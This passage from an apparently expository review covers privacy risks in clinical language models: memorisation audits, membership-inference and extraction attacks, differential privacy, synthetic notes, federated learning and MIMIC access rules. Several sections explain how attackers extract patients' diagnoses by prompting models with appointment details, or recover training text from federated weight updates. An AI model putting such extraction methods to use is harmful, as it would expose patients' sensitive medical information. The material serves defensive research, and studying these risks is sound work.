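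Two other attackers also had part of the patient's latest note. For the better informed of the two, 85.6% of the generated text matched the patient's records, compared with 4.8% for an attacker with only public facts. But these two were no better at recovering the diagnoses than the attacker with only the appointment details, so copying more text didn't necessarily reveal more about the patient's most sensitive conditions.

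### Separating memory from inference

The last column of the table comes from a comparison of matched groups. For each diagnosis, Ronaghi and colleagues selected 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it. In each set, 100 patients had the diagnosis and 100 did not. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes.

A model that tends to predict HIV for men of a certain age will be right about as often for men outside the training data as for those in it, so the difference between its scores on the two groups will be close to zero. If the model has memorised something about the patients in the training data, it will do better on them. With appointment details, the AUROC was higher for patients in the training data by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. The scores for patients outside the training data must therefore have been about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV,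 which means nearly all the success with HIV came from the patients' own records.

Among patients with HIV, the proportions of men and women differed noticeably between those in the training data and those outside it. But within each group, patients with and without HIV were well matched on sex, so the imbalance probably explains little of the difference.

The 0.91 for abortion is based only on generated notes that mentioned abortion, which were 76 of the 200 for patients in the training data. About 64 of those 76 patients had had an abortion. Roughly 100 of the 200 patients had had one, so the model left it out of the notes for about 36 of them. The 95% confidence interval was 0.84 to 0.98 for abortion and 0.70 to 0.93 for HIV. The score for depression was 0.58, which wasn't clearly better than guessing.

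When the model attributed an abortion to a patient in the training data, it was right 98% of the time, and for HIV it was right every time. An attacker could therefore trust a disclosure more than the lack of one. However, about half of the tested patients had the diagnosis being tested, while only 0.9% of the whole training set had HIV. Among typical patients, even a few false disclosures per thousand would make the model's HIV disclosures much less reliable.

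OpenAI's GPT-5 classified each generated note by whether it disclosed the diagnosis, and it initially flagged too many. A human reviewer rejected 19 of the 51 positive verdicts in a sample, mostly ones based only on symptoms, such as inferring anxiety from a racing heart. The researchers then checked all 1,084 positive verdicts based only on symptoms and reversed 890. The published scores use the corrected verdicts.

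### Template text

A 30-token match can be harmless if it is template text, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient doesn't have. With appointment details, 36% of the matched tokens were template text. The share was about 87.5% in the section that goes through the body system by system. Matches in the history of the present illness and the list of past illnesses were mostly specific to the patient and clinically revealing.

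Ronaghi and colleagues also searched the whole training set for each matched passage and found that 45% of the passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A model that reproduces "negative for chest pain" has memorised standard text from the practice's software rather than information about a particular patient. A hospital that counts all matches equally could reject a fairly safe model, or waste effort removing text that reveals nothing.

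Repetition within one patient's notes is more dangerous. Of the matched passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Models memorise repeated text more easily, so the copying and pasting Grattan and colleagues measured in progress notes probably makes leakage worse. A hospital could remove repeated passages before training, which would also remove some outdated statements.

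### How far the results apply to other models

Both the Yale and the Stanford models learned from identified notes. This is realistic for a hospital that trains a model for its own use, but most developers who plan to release a model de-identify the notes first. If software had replaced the names and shifted the dates, the details in a real appointment reminder would no longer match the training text, and an attacker would need another way to point the model to the right patient, such as identifiers that the software might have missed. The figures of 0.91 and 0.82 therefore don't apply to a model trained on de-identified notes, and neither study measured the equivalent figures for one.

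The Stanford model also had no chat training after it was trained on the notes. Such training might make a model less likely to continue a patient's note, but might also make it more likely to answer questions about the patient. The Llama 3 model in the Yale experiment memorised patient records despite earlier chat training, but nobody tested the effect of chat training afterwards. Safeguards can fail in any case. Asan Medical Center's *Security Breach Risk Assessment for Large-scale Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which attacks on a model trained on 26,434 patients' records had up to a 21.8% chance of exposing original data.

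Another reason to think the Stanford figures are high is that the researchers trained for three epochs and audited the final model. Its error on the notes of patients outside the training data was lowest after the first epoch and rose after each of the next two. A developer who stopped at the lowest error, as Li and colleagues did, would have stopped after one epoch and probably had a model that leaked less. Ronaghi and colleagues present their results as evidence that serious leakage can occur, not as an estimate of how much to expect elsewhere. That is a fair reading, and the evidence is enough to rule out releasing an unaudited model trained on identified notes.

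### Patients whom the average hides

Leakage also varies between patients. Earlier tests of membership inference on medical models did no better than chance, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, but those tests measured only the average risk. Suppose an attack is right half the time for 990 patients and always right for the other 10. It will be right 50.5% of the time overall, which looks like guessing even though those 10 patients have no protection.

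In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Moritz Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for each patient separately by attacking models trained on seven medical datasets, which included images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an account by Knolle's university, the Technical University of Munich, reports that the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but could link some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty. The attacks worked best on patients from groups with few members in the dataset, and on larger models. This fits what Jagannatha and colleagues found earlier, that patients with rare combinations of diagnoses were more exposed.

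The attacker needs access to the model, data about the patient that may have been in the training set, and the computing power to train similar models for comparison. De-identification doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker already knows whose data they are testing. In *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов*, a report on a Russian security-news site, Antipov (2026) notes that the study's datasets were anonymised, and that part of a record, such as some blood results, can be enough for the attack.

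How much membership in a training set reveals about a patient depends on how the developer chose the data. TUM gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether a cancer treatment will work. A patient's blood test may not show cancer, but being in the training set strongly suggests it, and an insurer who found out could charge the patient more. Membership in the Stanford training set would also be revealing, since every patient in it had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses.

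The risk is smaller for a coding model trained on all of a hospital's discharge summaries. Learning that a patient's record was in the training data would show only that the patient had once stayed at the hospital, which anyone with a copy of the discharge summary already knows. A model that returns only codes also can't reproduce a patient's notes. Returning a probability for each code gives an attacker more information, so the hospital could reduce the risk further by hiding the probabilities from outside users. The *Nature* study's success rates don't apply directly to models that write text, but its main lesson about averages does, so a hospital that audits a language model should report the results for its most exposed patients as well as the mean.

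Memorisation can harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), which builds on Knolle's work, found that training on a patient's past records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's future records, including some where the patient's health has changed. The model may be recognising the patient instead of the disease, and could miss a new illness or keep predicting an old one. This matters most to a hospital that trains on its own records, because it will later use the model on many of the same patients. The hospital can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on returning patients with its accuracy on similar patients who weren't in the training data.

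## Training with differential privacy, synthetic notes and federated learning

An audit can show that a model leaks, but passing one only shows that the attacks tried didn't work. Differential privacy changes the training procedure to set a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn from one record, even with attacks not yet invented. This reduces the model's accuracy, and it is easy to overestimate what the limit covers.

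Hospitals can also share synthetic notes in place of real ones, or use federated learning, which trains a model across several hospitals without moving their records. Neither approach has a mathematical privacy guarantee unless the developer adds differential privacy.

### What epsilon and delta promise

Suppose a hospital trains a model on all its notes, and then trains it again with one note left out. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. The procedure is differentially private if leaving out the note barely changes how likely each of those models is. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

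$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon limits the ratio between a result's probability with a given note in the training data and its probability without it. At epsilon 2, a result can be at most about 7 times as likely with the note as without it ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and at epsilon 6, at most about 403 times as likely. Delta is a small allowance for results that exceed the limit.

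These ratios also limit how much an attacker can learn about whether a note was in the training data. Leaving delta aside, an attacker who initially puts the chance at 50% can raise that estimate to at most 88% by studying a model trained at epsilon 2, or 99.8% at epsilon 6. If the initial estimate is one in a thousand, the limits are 0.7% and 29%. Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits, but a hospital that accepts epsilon 6 for that reason is again relying on known attacks being weak, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

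Delta should be well below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that did nothing except publish each record with probability delta would satisfy the definition of differential privacy. With 1,000 records and a delta of 1/1,000, it would publish one record on average.

Differential privacy limits only how much a patient's own record adds to what a model reveals about them. The model can still learn general patterns that expose individual patients. If it learns from thousands of notes that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for HIV, anyone who knows that a patient takes the drug can work out the diagnosis, even if the patient never visited the hospital that supplied the notes.

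Once a model has a differential privacy guarantee, later use of the model can't weaken that guarantee unless it involves going back to the private records. A hospital can therefore query the model any number of times or use it to write synthetic notes. But if the hospital trains a second differentially private model on the same records, the two models' epsilons add up.

### Clipping and noise

The usual training algorithm is called DP-SGD, for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on an example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD adds several steps:

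1. Draw a random batch of notes.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each note.
3. Measure the length of each gradient, and scale it down to a fixed limit $C$ if it is longer. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise to every number in the total, divide by the batch size $B$, and adjust the weights.
5. Calculate how much of the privacy budget (the chosen epsilon and delta) training has used so far, and stop before it runs out.

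The third and fourth steps together give the gradient that the model actually learns from:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays the same. Each note can therefore change the total by at most 1, and the noise hides whether any particular note changed it. The developer normally chooses epsilon, delta and the number of steps, and software calculates the required noise level $\sigma$ from them.

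Clipping gradients and adding noise both make the model less accurate. Notes that the model gets badly wrong have the largest gradients, so clipping reduces the influence of the examples it could learn most from. Noise has less effect on a pattern that occurs in thousands of notes, because their gradients add up, but it can hide a pattern that occurs in only five. A medical coding model trained this way should therefore do worst on rare codes. More data helps because it allows larger batches, which make the noise smaller relative to the sum of the gradients.

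### One note or one patient

The developer chooses what counts as a "record" in the definition, and most experiments on clinical text use a single note. This gives patients with several notes a weaker guarantee. For a patient with $k$ notes, epsilon is up to $k$ times the stated value, and delta grows even faster. The family-practice patients in the Stanford audit had an average of 14 notes. At epsilon 2 per note, a patient with 14 notes would have an epsilon of up to 28, and the guarantee would be worthless because $e^{28}$ is more than a trillion. Copying and pasting adds to the problem, because the same sentence about a patient may appear in 20 notes that each have their own limit.

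A developer can apply the privacy guarantee to each patient rather than each note by combining all of a patient's gradients before clipping. A patient with 14 notes then has no more influence on the model than a patient with one. Accuracy falls further because this discards more information and because each patient's contribution must be hidden among fewer others. The guarantee still doesn't cover everyone mentioned in the text, since a mother's breast cancer in her daughter's notes counts as part of the daughter's record.

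### Private training for diagnosis coding

A comparison from Imperial College London in November 2025 measured what differential privacy costs on the task from the earlier example, assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, used summaries from MIMIC-III and the 50 most common codes in ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10. They had 44,778 notes for training and 5,586 for testing. They built the same final classifier, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, in four ways:

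- Plain LoRA fine-tunes the model on the real notes without any privacy protection.
- Direct private training does the same with DP-SGD.
- The synthetic method uses DP-SGD to train a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, to write a summary for a given set of codes. That model writes 44,778 synthetic notes, and the classifier learns only from those.
- Distillation uses DP-SGD to train two of the larger models, each with half the privacy budget. One writes synthetic notes and the other scores them for every code. The classifier then learns to reproduce the scores, which contain more information than a yes or no for each code.

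In the synthetic and distillation methods, the final classifier never sees a real note, so it has the same guarantee as the larger models. Plain LoRA had a micro-F1 of 0.521. The private methods scored much lower:

| Private method | Micro-F1 at epsilon 2 | Micro-F1 at epsilon 4 | Micro-F1 at epsilon 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private training | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
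| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |

The best private model therefore kept 63% of the unprotected model's score, at an epsilon that gives only a very weak formal privacy guarantee. Its macro-F1 was 0.303, compared with 0.499 for plain LoRA. At epsilon 2, distillation did worse than direct private training, probably because each of its two larger models had an epsilon of only 1. Dufour and Duncan recommend distillation for epsilons of 4 and above. But at epsilon 6 it beat direct training by only 0.026, and they ran each experiment with a single random seed, so a repeat could reverse the order. Distillation also took 38 to 49 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 to 10 hours for direct private training and 3 hours for plain LoRA.

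The privately trained models are even less useful than their scores make them look. The summaries had an average of 4.5 codes each, so a program that assigned all 50 codes to every summary would have a precision of 0.09, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.165. The synthetic method's F1 of 0.22 isn't much better. Even the best private model made about 11 wrong decisions out of 50 per summary, compared with 5 for plain LoRA, so a human coder would probably work faster without its suggestions.

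Results were better for common conditions, as the effect of the noise would suggest. For coronary atherosclerosis, the fourth most common code, distillation at epsilon 6 had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for plain LoRA.

The reason the synthetic method failed is less clear. Dufour and Duncan blame the quality of the generated text, which lost much of the variety of real summaries. But the score hardly changed between epsilon 2 and epsilon 6, so privacy noise may not have been the main problem. The generator might have written poor training notes even without noise, which the comparison didn't test.

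Dufour and Duncan tested privacy in practice by training a membership-inference attack on the classifiers' output scores. The attack had an AUROC of 0.565 against plain LoRA and did no better than guessing against the private models (0.485 to 0.512). The results didn't depend on epsilon, and they infer that the presence of noise matters more than the exact budget. The test is too weak to support this, because the attack barely worked on the unprotected model and so had little chance of detecting a difference between epsilon 2 and epsilon 6. It also measured only the average risk.

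The experiment has other limits. The models processed only the first 512 tokens of each summary, about 17% of an average one, and the list of discharge diagnoses usually comes near the end. This lowered every score, and even the unprotected model scored well below what Wang and colleagues achieved with ordinary fine-tuning. The models were also small by current standards, at a billion parameters, and Dufour and Duncan cite earlier findings that larger models lose less accuracy under DP-SGD. All the notes came from one public dataset. A larger model trained on many more summaries, all complete, would probably lose less than 37% of its F1, but a hospital would have to run its own comparison to measure the loss.

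The guarantee in this experiment also applies to individual notes rather than patients. The 44,778 training notes came from 39,540 admissions, and some patients were presumably admitted more than once. Patients with several notes therefore had weaker protection than the stated epsilon implies.

### Synthetic notes written from private records

A hospital can fine-tune a language model on its own notes and share only the synthetic notes the model generates. Outsiders then can't query the model, which rules out many attacks, but if it has memorised a passage about a patient, that passage may appear in a synthetic note. Synthetic notes based on published case reports don't raise the same problem because they don't use private records.

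Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, tested whether a generator would reproduce its training text. They planted five invented passages in the training notes, with details such as names, addresses and dates of birth, and repeated each one 100 times. A generator trained without differential privacy reproduced three of the five, while one trained at epsilon 8 reproduced none. Since the guarantee covers one note at a time, the formal epsilon for a passage repeated 100 times would be 800, which is effectively no limit. Private training can evidently protect more than its formal guarantee covers, at least against the reproduction of long passages.

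Researchers at the universities of Manitoba, Laval and McGill in Canada looked for single identifiers instead, and found many. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, fine-tuned three models on 1,304 notes from i2b2-2014, a collection made for testing de-identification software. Realistic surrogates had already replaced the identifiers, so no real patient was at risk. The researchers extracted key phrases from each real note, removed known identifiers from the phrases, and asked the model to write a new note containing them. They then counted the real notes from which at least one identifier reappeared in the corresponding synthetic note. These are the averages over three runs, with up to 100 key phrases from each of two extraction programs:

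| Model | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Differential privacy at epsilon 1 cut the number of matches by more than two-thirds for GPT-2 but made almost no difference for Llama 3.1. With longer prompts, Llama 2 had slightly more matches at epsilon 1 than without differential privacy. Among the models trained with differential privacy, a larger epsilon was clearly associated with more matches in only three of the six combinations of model and prompt length, although nine runs per combination is too few to detect a modest effect.

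Sarkar and colleagues explain this by noting that the guarantee hides whether a whole note was in the training data, whereas they counted individual words. That explanation is only partly right. If a name occurs in only one note, the guarantee does limit how much training on that note can raise the model's probability of writing the name. The explanation works better for names that recur across notes, as many do in this collection, which follows patients over time.

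The guarantee also implies that memorisation can't account for all the matches. At epsilon 1, leaving a note out of the training data can reduce the chance that its identifiers reappear by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from the small allowance for delta. On average, at least nine of Llama 3.1's 27 matches would therefore have occurred even if the model had not been trained on the matched notes.

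Those matches most likely came from the prompts. In one example, the real note said that the patient worked at "Alaska Air". The prompt contained "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which it could have guessed without having seen the patient's record. When the researchers stopped removing identifiers from the prompts, the number of matches for Llama 3.1 at epsilon 1 rose from 27 to 293. The privacy guarantee covers fine-tuning but not the key phrases later taken from private notes for use in prompts. If a hospital generates notes this way, its model's epsilon therefore covers only part of the process.

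Sarkar and colleagues conclude that these synthetic notes wouldn't meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard. They recommend further safeguards, such as de-identifying the training notes first and filtering the output. They measured only how closely the text resembled the originals, so their study provides less evidence about whether the notes would be useful.

Wu and colleagues got better results with a system called Term2Note, which also protects the prompts. It divides a discharge summary into up to six sections, extracts the medical terms from each, and adds noise to a numerical representation of the terms. A generator trained with DP-SGD on 122,000 notes from MIMIC-IV then writes each section from the altered list. The system writes several versions of every note and keeps the most fluent.

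They then trained a classifier to assign summaries to 20 broad groups of diagnosis codes. Trained on real notes, it had a micro-F1 of 0.570. Trained on synthetic versions of the same notes, it scored 0.519 at epsilon 2, 0.548 at epsilon 5 and 0.523 at epsilon 8. The loss was far smaller than in the Imperial comparison, but the task was easier and the experiment was tiny. The researchers had set aside 204 notes and used about 160 at a time for training, so even the classifier trained on real notes had very little to learn from. Training on synthetic notes generated without privacy protection gave a score of 0.492, lower than all three private versions, which suggests that much of the variation is chance. The result shows that a small set of private synthetic notes can be nearly as useful as an equally small set of real ones, but not that a hospital could replace 100,000 real summaries with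 synthetic ones.

The two physicians who reviewed Term2Note's output thought many notes were plausible discharge summaries. One found no clinical problems in 45% of the notes reviewed, while the other found errors such as calling omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, an antibiotic. A model trained on such notes could learn the errors along with the style. Wu and colleagues warn that their privacy guarantee applies to each note rather than to each patient.

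### Federated averaging

Federated learning deals with a different problem. Several hospitals want to train one model, but none of them can send its records to the others. In the most common version, federated averaging, a coordinating server sends each hospital a copy of the current model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns the new weights, along with the number of training examples it used. The server then averages the weights:

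$$w^{(t+1)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,w_k^{(t+1)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of hospitals, $w_k^{(t+1)}$ is the weights from hospital $k$ after its latest training, $n_k$ is its number of examples, and $N$ is the total number of examples across all hospitals. The server sends the averaged weights back to the hospitals, and the next round starts from them.

*FedMann* (Sommers, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure at two real sites, the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system and Boston Medical Center. The model predicted which patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would not receive the recommended treatment. The sites had about 2,932 and 157 patients for training, so the VA's weights made up 95% of the average. On Boston Medical Center's test patients, the shared model had an AUROC of 0.68 and the hospital's own model had 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to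 chance.

Staff exchanged the files by hand through a private online repository, which avoided the dedicated servers and firewall changes that automated systems need. Only the weights and patient counts left each site. But the model was a logistic regression with 29 parameters. A language model has billions, and even a LoRA correction contains hundreds of thousands or more, so either can hold much more patient information.

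### What the updates can reveal

In federated learning, patient records stay in the hospital, but the weights that leave it are the result of training on those records. In many language models, each word or word fragment has its own row of input weights, and a simple training step on a batch changes the rows only for words that occur in it. Someone who compares the model before and after that step can therefore list the words. An attacker can also search for the training text by adjusting a guess until it produces the same change in the weights. Such attacks can expose large parts of the training data, according to the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*.

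The attacks are hardest when a hospital trains on thousands of notes before returning anything, because the update then mixes all of them. With LoRA, attackers can't use the word rows as a shortcut if the developer leaves those rows unchanged. Hospitals can also use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. This achieves little with only two hospitals, since each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) consider the existing defences only partial in *SoK*, a review of privacy in medical language models.

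None of these measures affects what the finished model has memorised. Every participating hospital gets a copy of the model, so a patient's details could reach several institutions that have never treated the patient. Each hospital can limit this risk by training its copy with DP-SGD, though this reduces accuracy, as already described. The legal tests for trained weights would also apply to the updates.

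### Language models trained across hospitals

Many federated studies simulate the hospitals. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025), for example, divided one dataset of discharge summaries among 20 simulated hospitals. Research in medical imaging has gone beyond simulation. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes a model for heart scans that eight German university hospitals trained together from behind their own firewalls.

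For patient records, the closest equivalent with published accuracy figures used coded data instead of notes. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with Llama's architecture to predict the next event in a patient's stay, such as a laboratory result or a transfer between departments. The records covered 122,251 intensive-care patients: 22,000 from the University of Chicago, 65,756 from Northwestern Medicine and 34,495 from MIMIC. Clinical experts had first converted all three datasets to a common format, because averaging model weights makes little sense if the same code means different things at different hospitals.

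The researchers used the model's summary of each patient's first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. Models trained at a single site had a mean AUROC of 0.810 on that site's own patients. Training on the pooled records of all three sites raised this to only 0.816. In a comparison that used shorter training runs, federated averaging performed nearly as well as pooled training, and most of the improvement came within the first 5 to 10 rounds. Hospitals with few records gained most from the shared model. Once a hospital had about 3,000 training examples, its own model was competitive with the shared one.

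Federated averaging therefore worked almost as well as pooling the records, but pooling helped these large hospitals only slightly. Because the researchers also pooled the records for comparison, the study doesn't show how training would go if the three institutions could not share them.

In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used existing annotated datasets in place of live hospitals. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to find problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical notes, and the relations between them. The sites exchanged only LoRA updates, which reduced the amount of data sent by 98.5%. With two sites, MIMIC-III and a collection of sample medical transcriptions, the federated model's F1 for finding terms in MIMIC-III was 0.850, compared with 0.856 for a model trained on the pooled notes. With three sites,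 the largest gap between federated and pooled training was 0.037.

The reported F1 scores probably overstate the federated model's advantage over single-site training. For relations in MIMIC-III, the federated model scored 0.860 and single-site training scored 0.648, but the single-site score is an average of two models, one trained on MIMIC-III and one trained on the other dataset. For a hospital that already trains on its own notes, the relevant comparison is with the model trained on MIMIC-III, and the gain would probably be less than 0.21.

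The Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network tried this with real institutions. From 2022 to 2025, nine organisations in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia worked on training language models to find medical implants and adverse drug reactions in patients' notes. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, describe the experience but give no accuracy figures. Configuring firewalls took weeks, and the partners spent months agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct. Every site needed people who could run and debug the training, and some sites may have had only one graphics processor while others had large clusters. There was also no European legal framework designed for training across several countries, and national interpretations of the GDPR differed.

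Peltonen and Chomutare still think federated learning is the most promising way for hospitals to train models together, but they expect most of the budget to go to coordination and governance. They also point out that it is unclear who owns a model trained on several institutions' records. Hospitals would need to settle ownership before any of them could release or sell the model.

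## The public datasets used in place of hospital records

Most research groups can't get several hospitals to train a model together, and many can't get records from even one, so they use substitute datasets. Some of these are real patient records that a hospital has de-identified and released, usually only to researchers who apply and sign an agreement. The text that anyone can download comes mostly from journals, examinations or other language models.

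### What the datasets contain

| Dataset | Origin and years | Size | Language | Type of care | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2001–2012 | 52,723 discharge summaries, plus many other notes | English | Intensive care | Training course and signed agreement |
| MIMIC-IV-Note | Same hospital, 2008–2019 | 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports | English | Emergency and hospital care | Training course and signed agreement |
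| eICU | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | About 200,000 stays, mainly coded records | English | Intensive care | Training course and signed agreement |
| i2b2/n2c2 | Mostly Boston hospitals, released since 2006 | Usually a few hundred to about 1,300 notes per task | English | Varies by task | Application and signed agreement |
| PMC-Patients | Case reports in medical journals | About 167,000 patient summaries | English | All specialties, often unusual cases | Free download, non-commercial use |
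| MTSamples | Sample transcriptions from a US website, undated | About 5,000 documents | English | Many specialties | Free to read online |
| MedQA | Medical licensing examinations, released 2020 | 61,097 questions | English and Chinese | None | Free download |
| Asclepius notes | Written by GPT-3.5 from PMC-Patients, 2023 | About 158,000 notes | English | Imitation discharge summaries | Free download, non-commercial use |

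The MIMIC-III figures are from *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), which reports that those summaries cover 41,126 patients. MIMIC-III also has nursing notes, physicians' progress notes and consultation notes. The newer collection covers a wider range of patients but fewer kinds of text. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes only discharge summaries and radiology reports. A model trained on it learns how doctors summarise a stay at the end, but not how staff document it from day to day. Developers who need progress notes have to use MIMIC-III, whose records end in 2012.

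MIMIC-IV's notes also look different from the ones a hospital would give a model because they have underscores in place of names and dates. *Natural Language Processing framework for identifying abdominal aortic aneurysm repairs* replaced some of these underscores with invented names, dates and record numbers to make the notes more realistic, but left those in the narrative. The paper also dates the notes to 2008–2022 rather than 2008–2019, which readers can't easily check because MIMIC's dates are shifted.

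eICU is the only dataset in the table that covers many hospitals and keeps them separate, so researchers can train on some and test on others. But it is mainly a coded dataset and contains few ordinary notes. It can't replace discharge summaries for training a coding model.

The i2b2 and n2c2 collections come from a series of research competitions in which teams searched notes for drugs, diagnoses or identifiers. Experts marked the correct answers, which makes the collections valuable for testing but keeps them small. Some of their notes are from MIMIC. PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC and eICU, lists a MIMIC training set for the 2011 competition in its archive, and a 2018 task on drug side effects used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. A developer who trains a model on MIMIC and tests it on one of these collections may therefore be testing it on notes from its training data.

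Published case reports describe real patients, usually with their consent, and anyone can read them. Doctors write them for strangers, so they contain full sentences, a clear sequence of events, and little of the shorthand and copied text found in charts. They also over-represent rare diseases, since a journal is unlikely to publish an ordinary case of pneumonia. Sample transcriptions are closer in form to real notes, but there are only a few thousand of them and their origins are poorly documented.

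Examination questions are the least like patient records. Each question gives the relevant facts in a paragraph and has one correct answer, whereas a clinician or coder has to find those facts in a long chart and decide which statements are out of date. General models already answer more than 95% of MedQA's American questions correctly, so their scores barely distinguish them. The size of MedQA in the table is from *A roadmap for medical large language models*.

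### Asclepius and its synthetic notes

Asclepius is an attempt to produce notes that read like a hospital's without using hospital records. Its developers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the case reports in PMC-Patients as discharge summaries, then write questions and answers about them. They fine-tuned open models on the results and released both the notes and the models.

The developers also trained a version on real MIMIC-III notes. The two versions did about equally well on questions about real notes, and the developers concluded that synthetic notes are a viable substitute. This is good evidence for tasks such as answering a question from a note placed in the prompt, where the model mainly has to interpret the text it is given. It is weaker evidence for coding, which depends on how often each condition occurs and how a hospital's doctors describe it. GPT-3.5 could add abbreviations and headings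 to a case report, but it had no information about a particular hospital's habits. The developers also still needed real notes to test the model, which they got from MIMIC.

### Access through PhysioNet

The MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology manages access to MIMIC through PhysioNet, which started in 1999 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* calls the database "publicly available". Access is free, but according to MIMIC's website, researchers must first complete a course on research with human subjects, apply for approval as a "credentialed" user, and sign a data use agreement. Students and postdocs must also name a supervisor as a reference.

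Under the current agreement from PhysioNet, a user promises to:

- make no attempt to identify any person or institution in the data, and report any identifying information they find;
- keep the data secure and not share access with anyone else;
- use the data only for lawful scientific research;
- publish the code behind any results they release openly.

Either side can end the agreement, but the user's obligations continue afterwards. These limits come from the contract. The notes meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, so the Privacy Rule alone would allow much wider use. The agreement gives patients some protection against the risk of re-identification that remains after identifiers are removed.

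Access has become harder for some researchers. Roger Mark, a founder of PhysioNet who died in 2026, wanted medical data to be open to "essentially the entire world community of research people". But since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela from some of its controlled datasets to comply with a US Department of Justice rule, as PhysioNet's *2025 News* (2025) explains. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) warned all applicants of significant delays because of staffing changes at the small MIT team on which the field depends.

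### Sending MIMIC notes to a commercial model

A researcher who pastes a MIMIC note into ChatGPT gives it to a company that hasn't signed the data use agreement. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled this out but suggested several cloud services that researchers could use instead, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off.

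In *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (24 September 2025), PhysioNet no longer recommends any company and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers may use a cloud service only if they can verify that it doesn't store the data, train on it or let staff read it. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service may keep logs or temporary copies.

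The notice is slightly contradictory because it says the agreement forbids sending the data through an API (a connection that lets one program use another over the internet), but then sets conditions for doing so. The most likely explanation is that PhysioNet treats a service that keeps none of the data like a computer the researcher rents, rather than as a third party. The agreement doesn't say this, so a researcher has to rely on the notice.

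These rules affect which models researchers test. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* used only locally run Llama models on its MIMIC notes because of the restrictions. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested open models on MIMIC and on records from Minnesota, but tested GPT-4o and Gemini on published case reports. Commercial and open models may therefore be tested on different kinds of text in the same study, and case reports are generally easier to read than charts.

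Other researchers do use commercial models on MIMIC. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read MIMIC-III notes from 702 admissions. The model wrote 6,900 questions about what would happen later in each stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and took the answers from later notes. Fine-tuning an open 120-billion-parameter model on 6,400 of these questions raised its AUROC on the other 500 from 0.699 to 0.799, about the same as GPT-5's 0.795. The researchers, who work for the company Lightning Rod Labs, say they used only providers they had confirmed met the data terms. They illustrated their method with an invented patient to comply with the agreement.

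### Releasing or selling a model trained on MIMIC

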